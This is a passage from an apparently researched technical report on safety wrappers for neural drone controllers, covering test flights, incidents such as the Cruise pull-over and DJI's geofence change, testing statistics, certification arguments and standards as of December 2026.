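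Flights have continued in related projects. Shield AI (2025), a defence company, reports that a ground-collision monitor built for a multi-monitor design first flew on a Cessna 170 in June 2025. Because that flight used only one monitor, it didn't test how several would share control. Ancel (2024) describes more than 100 flight experiments with software that assesses several hazards on board. At first the software only recorded the manoeuvres it would have ordered, and later it steered the aircraft. Recording first lets engineers review each decision and find bad rankings before the software can steer the aircraft.

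### When the wrapper flies into a tree

Even a sensible ranking fails if the manoeuvre it selects is dangerous. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) tests a wrapper around a neural controller that flies a simulated quadrotor through forests, using a camera with a field of view of only 73 degrees. Lee calls the wrapper a shield, but it works mainly like a barrier filter. It keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and reduces any command that would bring the drone towards one too fast. If the drone still gets within 45 cm of an obstacle, the wrapper takes over, flies it back along its path, and then nudges it towards the next waypoint.

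In a trial of 36 missions, the first version cut crashes from 27 to 11, but the wrapper was flying the drone in 10 of those 11. The wrapper takes over when a crash is already likely, so this alone doesn't prove it was at fault, but the direction of flight is stronger evidence. Eight of the ten collisions were with trees beside or behind the camera. In every crash for which Lee could determine the direction, the drone was moving out of the camera's view, compared with 5 of 24 collisions without the wrapper.

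Lee then changed the wrapper so that it also checks its own retreat against the remembered obstacles, and slowed the retreat from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s. The main test compared flights with and without the revised wrapper on the same 180 missions:

| Result | Network alone | With revised wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the final waypoint | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crashed | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

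The drone crashed only without the wrapper in 98 missions and only with it in 8. The wrapper didn't necessarily cause those eight crashes, because chance strongly affects how each mission ends. But the revised wrapper did not eliminate the first version's problem. In the 36 trial missions, 7 of its 9 crashes still happened while it was in control, now mostly into trees the camera could see. Lee points out that the filter looks 0.4 seconds ahead, which covers the drone's initial delay of 0.24 seconds but not the gradual response that follows.

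Lee, the only author, works for the company that developed the system. The simulated forests had no wind or moving obstacles, and the drone averaged only about 1.2 m/s. Lee also used 36 of the 180 missions to improve the wrapper, although the success rate on the other 144 was almost the same, at 52.1%. The improvement over the unprotected network is too large to be chance, but more than a fifth of missions still ended in a crash, so the wrapper is far from ready for real flights. Lee says it carries no safety guarantee.

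### Safe but stuck

The increase in timeouts shows another drawback of the wrapper. Most of the drones that ran out of time were flying between waypoints with repeated interruptions from the wrapper, rather than hovering in front of a tree. They had typically reached 71% of their waypoints at 0.85 m/s. The wrapper limited their speed for an average of 25 seconds per mission because they were moving in a direction the camera couldn't see, compared with 11.4 seconds in successful missions.

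The first version made this worse by also limiting the drone to 1 m/s whenever the network's internal predictions disagreed too much, which happened for 18 seconds per mission. Twelve of the 36 trial missions timed out, compared with none for the network alone. After Lee switched the speed limit off, timeouts fell to seven.

The safety proof doesn't show that the drone will reach its destination, but the wrapper can detect a lack of progress. Lee's program nudges the drone if it has come less than 0.3 m closer to its waypoint in five seconds. Lee also suggests turning the camera before the drone moves sideways. This might let the drone fly faster without more risk, but Lee has not tested it.

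A stuck drone is safe only while its battery lasts. If the example drone hovers in front of an obstacle until it has 40 seconds of power left, its wrapper has created the conflict described at the start of this section. A better wrapper would turn the drone back while it can still reach a permitted landing site, even if that means abandoning the delivery.

### The car that pulled over

A fallback that is right for most emergencies can also be terrible for one. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the taxi braked hard and steered to the right but still hit her. After it stopped, its software had to choose between staying in place and pulling over out of traffic.

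The choice depended on the type of collision, including where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this one as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over while the woman was under it. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* states that the car had not detected her there and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 m). She survived with injuries.

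According to Carrier Management (2024), General Motors hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and Exponent found that the software had the wrong location for the woman, the wrong point of impact and the wrong position for the car itself. Pulling over normally protects passengers and other traffic, so the rule was reasonable, but these errors made it harmful.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. The company also paid a $500,000 criminal fine because its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had left out the dragging. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025). By then, Cruise had stopped operating and none of its software was running on public roads.

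After a collision, the sensors may be damaged, and a person may be where no sensor can detect them. A cautious designer would therefore require positive evidence that the space under and around the vehicle is clear before it moves again. Staying put can also be wrong, for example on a railway crossing, so the rules need to specify when the vehicle may do that too.

The drone's fallbacks can also cause harm. Full braking can cause a collision with a drone close behind. Hovering is dangerous in a helicopter's path, as is landing when above a road or cutting the power above people. If a propeller has caught in someone's clothing, climbing away could injure them. For each fallback, the engineer should write down the conditions under which it is safe and which fallback to use when those conditions are uncertain.

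### A lock that became a warning

Some rules do harm by forbidding too much. A lock that keeps a drone out of a no-fly zone also blocks flights its operator has permission to make, such as an airport roof inspection, unless someone unlocks the drone first. DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, voluntarily began including such locks in its drones in 2013.

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing the locks on its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. DJI (2025) says its apps now show the FAA's zones instead of the company's own. The former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but doesn't stop the drone. Pilots still need the FAA's authorisation to fly there. DJI's reasons were that the operator has final responsibility under the law, official zone data now exists, and Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone in flight, makes enforcement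 easier. The company had begun making the same change in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024.

heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* leaves open whether US restrictions on DJI also influenced the decision. The European change a year earlier suggests that they were not the main reason.

Critics expected more dangerous flights. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* warned that ordinary users could now fly over airports, military bases and wildfires, and that hundreds of sensitive sites might have to buy defences against drones. Hunterbrook's investment affiliate is a reason for some caution about its framing. Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* noted that pilots can easily ignore DJI's warning, but that the FAA doesn't require manufacturers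 to block these flights.

The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cited a recent collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft in California as a reason to doubt that all pilots follow the rules. That doubt is fair, but the collision happened days before DJI removed the locks, so the locks hadn't prevented it. To find out whether critics of the removal were right, someone would have to compare incursions per flight before and after it.

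The US government has since restricted DJI over concerns about espionage, not geofencing. ASIS's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* reports that in December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, banned new sales of foreign-made drones.

DJI's solution depends on a human pilot who reads the warning and can be fined for ignoring it. A neural controller can't take legal responsibility, and the warning has no effect on its commands unless its training included it. Its wrapper therefore has to keep the lock and provide another way to let authorised flights through.

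### Who may override the wrapper

Auto GCAS lets pilots override it before an emergency but restricts overrides during one. NASA says that if pilots leave the system on and don't react to its warning, it locks the controls until the recovery is over. Skoog likewise told Aviation Week that the system briefly locks the pilot out. These statements are hard to reconcile with Lockheed Martin's account that the pilot in the 2016 rescue pulled harder during the manoeuvre, so the lock may not block every input.

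Limiting last-moment overrides makes sense for the drone too, because the wrapper acts when almost no time remains. Suppose a remote operator cancels the braking 38.3 m from the boundary and changes their mind one second later. The drone is now 23.3 m away but needs 25.5 m to stop, including the distance it travels during the 0.2 seconds the motors and airframe take to respond. It therefore stops 2.2 m inside the zone, even if the network kept the drone's speed constant and the position reading was exact.

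An override that relaxes a rule should therefore come early and cover as little as possible. For example, if a fire brigade got permission to enter one zone for ten minutes, the wrapper would ignore that zone for that time but still enforce the rule about other aircraft. The wrapper should accept the permission only from an authenticated person, since an attacker could otherwise open any zone by radio.

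Orders to stop or land can be easier to give. For future flights of the Aero-VPA drone, Lee plans to have a safety pilot with a radio override and to keep the geofence and the autopilot's own failsafe active. But a stop order can also do harm, for example if the drone is in the helicopter's path. The wrapper should therefore treat "stop" as a request for the safest available fallback, and a separate control should cut the motors if the wrapper has failed.

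In the battery example, the drone has only 10 seconds to spare if it flies to the field at once. A remote operator is unlikely to understand the situation and get permission from the zone's owner in that time. Before take-off, the owner could decide whether a drone may land in the field in an emergency, and the engineer could include that decision in the ranking.

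## Testing the wrapper and getting it approved

The safety theorem guarantees that the example drone stays out of the no-fly zone if certain assumptions hold. An assessor needs tests to check whether they do, and whether the wrapped drone still does its job. Cheap tests come first because they catch faults that would be expensive or dangerous to discover in flight.

### From recorded flights to real ones

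The engineer first tests the monitor alone by feeding it recordings of past flights and sending its output to a file instead of the motors. If those flights also carried a reference receiver accurate to a few centimetres, the engineer can compare every alarm with the drone's true position. Few recordings come near a real no-fly zone, but the engineer can draw imaginary boundaries across the recorded path. Fifty boundaries across a straight kilometre flown at 15 m/s give 50 approaches, and in each the monitor should call for braking at the first check less than 38.3 m from the boundary. These approaches share one day's weather and one set of sensors, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 separate flights. A recording also can't show what an intervention would have done, because the drone continued on its original path.

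**Simulation with a hostile controller.** In a simulator, the engineer replaces the network with a controller built to break the rule. Random commands are a weak test. If the controller picks a new acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s² in each of the 20 control cycles that fit into the 0.4-second delay, the drone's speed typically changes by about 0.26 m/s, while the safety calculation allows for a gain of 2 m/s. A controller that always picks the command that shrinks the margin fastest gains the full 2 m/s. The hostile controller should also hover at the limit and then accelerate hard toward the zone, turn in from a path along the edge, and send late or meaningless numbers. The engineer then repeats the simulations with the real network, because only those runs show how often the wrapper will intervene in normal use.

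**Injected faults and delays.** Next, the engineer breaks the theorem's assumptions one at a time, with frozen positions, missing messages, weaker brakes or longer delays, and records when the first violation occurs, which should be just beyond the stated limit. If the delay grows from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds while the reported position is off by 3 m, a hostile controller should get the drone about 3.5 m into the zone. If the simulated drone still stops outside, the hostile controller may have missed the worst case, so the result doesn't prove that the wrapper is better than promised.

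The engineer then repeats the same tests on the drone's own computer, with a simulator supplying the sensor readings. The operating system can delay the fallback, as in SOTER's crashes, so the engineer loads the processor as heavily as the network ever could and records the slowest response. ASTM's standard for wrappers, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. They must also ensure that switching causes no harmful jolts and that the system detects and handles failures of the wrapper's own parts. An engineer can test the last requirement by deliberately stopping the monitor or the fallback.

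The first flights use an imaginary zone over an empty field, so that an overshoot harms nobody, and a safety pilot has a separate way to stop the drone. Later flights increase the speed in steps. Under the assumptions that give 38.3 m at 15 m/s, the wrapper should hand over control 10.3 m from the zone at 5 m/s and 21.8 m from it at 10 m/s. The engineer should record the distance left after each stop, because a stop with 10 cm to spare and one with 10 m both count as passes.

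After a change, testing restarts at the earliest stage the change affects. A heavier battery requires new simulations and braking tests. A retrained network requires repeating the tests that used the real network, but the results from tests with the hostile controller remain valid.

### What to count

| Measure | What belongs in the count |
|---|---|
| Violations | The drone's true position is inside the zone, whatever its log shows |
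| Interventions per hour | The motors receive anything other than the network's command |
| Needless interventions | The network would have stayed out by itself |
| Missed interventions | The drone leaves the safe set before the wrapper acts, even if it then stops in time |
| Unfinished missions | The drone turns back, lands early or runs out of time |
| Harm during fallback | The fallback manoeuvre causes a collision, an injury or damage |

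To decide whether an intervention was needless, the engineer simulates what the network would have done from the same state without the wrapper. Some needless interventions are unavoidable because the proof must hold even if the network doesn't brake by itself. ASTM allows some false alarms. It recommends that the designer write an acceptable rate into the specification and prevent frequent switching between the network and the fallback.

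Missed interventions matter even when no violation follows, because the drone may have stayed out of the zone only by luck. If the monitor reacts at 33 m instead of 38.3 m on a calm day, with an accurate position and a network that holds its speed, the drone still stops outside the zone, and a test that counts only violations would pass this wrapper.

Hourly rates can also mislead. Two interventions in 100 hours is a low rate, but if the drone approached a zone only twice in that time, the monitor had to intervene on every approach. An assessor should ask for the rate per approach as well as per hour.

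The designer should set limits for all six measures before testing begins, because a wrapper can avoid every violation by never letting the drone take off. Lee's Aero-VPA showed a milder form of this problem when it prevented many crashes but more missions timed out.

### What a clean record proves

A wrapper that passes 14 independent tests, as many as the F-16 filter passed, could still have a failure rate of almost one in five at 95% confidence. If it fails each test with probability p, it passes all 14 with probability (1 − p)¹⁴, which falls to 5% when p is 19.3%.

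| Independent tests, all passed | Failure chance still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If failures occur at a constant rate r per flight hour, the probability of flying n hours without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand such hours, the rate could still be as high as one failure every 333 hours, and showing that a system meets the airliner limit would take three billion failure-free hours. If one failure occurs in the n hours, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. A team that fixes the fault can't drop the failure from the record and keep the hours, because those hours were flown with the old version.

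An assessor can demonstrate a low violation rate in far fewer flight hours by measuring separately how often the network would enter a no-fly zone without the wrapper and how often the wrapper fails to stop it. If the network would have entered a zone 10 times in 1,000 flight hours, the true rate is at most 17 times per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. If the wrapper also stops the drone in all of 3,000 staged approaches, which take 50 hours at one minute each, it fails at most once in 1,000 approaches, again at 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one violation in about 59,000 hours, with at least 90% confidence. Showing the same through ordinary flying would take more than 100,000 hours without a violation.

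The multiplication means little unless the staged approaches resemble the real ones. Even then, it would take about 50 million flawless approaches to demonstrate a rate of one violation in a billion hours.

### Proof for the wrapper, tests for its assumptions

Engineers have to rely on the proof to show that the wrapper's logic is correct, because test flights can cover only a tiny share of the commands a network might send. Tests are better suited to checking the proof's assumptions, which a drone exercises constantly as it flies. At ten position readings a second, one hour of flight gives 36,000 comparisons with a reference receiver, although readings taken seconds apart are not independent because they depend on the same satellites and buildings. Engineers can also measure braking at every stop, even when no zone is nearby. If the proof assumes the drone can brake at 5 m/s² and it manages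 only 4.2, they learn of the fault long before it causes a violation.

Zheng and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. In their scheme, verification supplies monitors and constraints, testing supplies known failure modes and thresholds, and each counterexample from testing goes back into verification. They still consider certification over a system's whole life an open research problem.

The 3/n limit also applies to tests of the assumptions. A claim of one failure in a billion hours would need further support, such as a physical limit on how fast the drone can fly or several sensors that fail for different reasons.

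### The certification argument

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out how a neural controller behind a filter could meet MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's list of airworthiness criteria. Those criteria assume that engineers can verify the controller itself:

verified controller + verified vehicle → safe vehicle

With a filter, the argument becomes

simpler checks on the controller + verified filter + simpler checks on the vehicle → safe vehicle

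One argument given for the change is that traditional verification needs hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The study cited for this figure is about miles driven by autonomous cars, but the three billion hours that follow from aviation's own limit are also impossible to fly.

The team went through two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network can't practically meet by the usual methods. One requires an evaluation of the software to eliminate hazardous events, and the other a plan for verifying every function of the integrated system. For these they wrote an assurance argument, a tree in which a main claim rests on smaller claims and each branch ends in evidence. In outline, it runs as follows:

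1. The network and filter together send the vehicle only commands that keep it within its safety constraints, now and for as long as they stay in control.
2. This is true because every network command passes through the filter, and the filter lets out only commands that satisfy the constraints.
3. The filter can do this because a fast and reliable algorithm exists, each constraint has a correct barrier function, and some command always satisfies all of them together.
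4. The finished hardware and software carry out this design without faults that would defeat it.

The third step needs the most support. The evidence for the barrier functions includes the authority's approval of each constraint, a comparison of the motion model with a more detailed simulation, a table of limits on disturbances, documented delays and plots of what the vehicle does in extreme cases. The team counts 51 pieces of evidence that the whole argument needs, but its table of evidence types adds up to 55. Mathematical analysis is the largest group, with 11. Tests of the complete system in typical and extreme scenarios also support the main claim, but the team says they can't establish it by themselves.

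If the safety claim rests on the wrapper, the developer doesn't have to show that the network avoids the no-fly zone, only that it can't bypass or disturb the wrapper. The wrapper must then meet the standard that would otherwise have applied to the network. ASTM recommends developing the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the software that checks their inputs as rigorously as the consequences of a failure in the unproved controller require. If that failure could kill people, all four need the most rigorous development. An advantage of this approach is that the 2021 version of ASTM's standard lets a manufacturer upgrade the controller after certification with few changes to the approval.

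Rowanhill and colleagues acknowledge that the argument covers only the hazards that the constraints rule out, so it meets the first of the two criteria only in part. It would not cover an unlisted crane, for example. They also lacked the time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on vehicle control. They propose a method but describe no aircraft that has passed certification with it.

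### When a wrapper is the wrong answer

Hobbs and colleagues caution that a wrapper is not always appropriate. ASTM tells designers not to use one to make up for a badly designed controller.

ASTM's definition of coverage helps to identify unsuitable cases:

coverage = states where some fallback works ∩ states where some monitor works

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. Designers must ensure that the aircraft relies on the wrapper only inside this set. Taken literally, however, the formula includes places where the wrapper cannot monitor every rule. In a street between tall buildings, a drone may lose its satellite position while its air-pressure sensor still measures height. The street satisfies the formula because the height monitor and an emergency landing both work there, but no monitor could detect the drone drifting into a no-fly zone. An assessor should therefore ask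 for the coverage of each rule separately.

Together with the failures in earlier sections, this gives an assessor several reasons to reject a wrapper or send it back:

- **The sensors detect the danger too late.** A camera that recognises wires at 20 m can't protect a drone that needs 38.3 m.
- **Part of the mission has no safe fallback.** Above a dense crowd, a drone with a failing battery can't safely hover, land or cut its motors.
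- **The monitor is as hard to check as the controller,** for example because it needs a large network of its own to recognise the hazard.
- **Nobody can state the harm as a condition** that a program could evaluate in flight.
- **The network needs saving all the time.** Each rescue is another chance for the wrapper to fail.
- **A conventional controller would do the job.** If engineers can prove that an ordinary autopilot flies the route safely, a network with a wrapper only adds parts that can fail.

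### Where the rules stand in December 2026

ASTM lists F3269-21 as an active standard. It is voluntary, so it helps an applicant only if the regulator or the customer accepts it. Of the current documents, it is the most specific about monitors and fallbacks. It requires the monitor to select exactly one source of commands at any moment, and to be able to switch between fallbacks as well as to and from the network. A fallback may use only checked data, and its command must be ready when the monitor selects that fallback. If monitors can disagree, the designer must include an arbitrator to decide between them, which a wrapper with conflicting rules needs anyway. The standard doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software.

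A standard for the learned component itself is still a draft. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019 as ARP6983/ED-324. The draft was open for public comment until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so guidance suited to drone pilots trained by that method will take longer.

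Europe's regulator, EASA, has published guidance on machine learning. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, report that EASA, the FAA and the joint draft all place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, bound it with hard constraints and keep a human supervising. They describe the regulators' documents as concept papers and roadmaps. An applicant can learn from such papers what an agency is likely to expect, but they aren't binding. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that builds systems on this pattern, so they have an interest in finding that regulators agree on it.

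In the United States, rules in force since 2016 require most commercial drones to stay within the pilot's sight unless the operator gets an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA has also written airworthiness criteria for specific models. One set, in the Federal Register (2022), covers the Wingcopter 198, a highly automated 53-pound delivery drone. One pilot may supervise up to 20 of them.

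A proposed rule called Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case work for flights beyond visual range. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates. The fact sheet doesn't name those standards, so a designer can't assume F3269 will be among them. Drones would have to detect and avoid cooperating aircraft automatically, and operators would need procedures for lost communications. Operators would also have to report unplanned landings and malfunctions that lead to flights into unauthorised areas. They would therefore have to tell the FAA about any geofence violation caused by a faulty wrapper, and about some of the emergency landings the wrapper triggers.

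Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. A wrapper's designer has to consider this because a monitor that relies on broadcasts can't detect such an aircraft, and the aircraft's pilot may not see a small drone in time. The FAA reopened the comment period on the proposal, and its *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* specifically requests comments on how aircraft make themselves visible electronically. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. The White House has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July, and the FAA had not issued it as of 3 December, four days before the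 legal deadline.

### A checklist for the assessor

From ASTM's requirements and recommendations:

1. For each rule, where do the monitor and a fallback both work, and what keeps the drone inside that area?
2. What is the longest measured delay from sensor reading to completed recovery, with the computer under full load?
3. Does the wrapper check every input for plausibility, and does it know how accurate and how old each one is?
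4. What happens if the monitor, the switch or the fallback fails?
5. What rate of false alarms does the specification allow, and did the test flights stay below it?

From Rowanhill and colleagues' argument:

6. Has the authority approved each safety constraint in writing?
7. Which measurements support the motion model and the limits on wind and delay?
8. Does a permitted command exist in every safe state, with all constraints active at once?
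9. Which hazards do the constraints leave out, and what protects people from those?

From the FAA's proposed rule:

10. What does the drone do when it loses its radio link?
11. Do the flight records show every unplanned landing and every entry into an unauthorised area?
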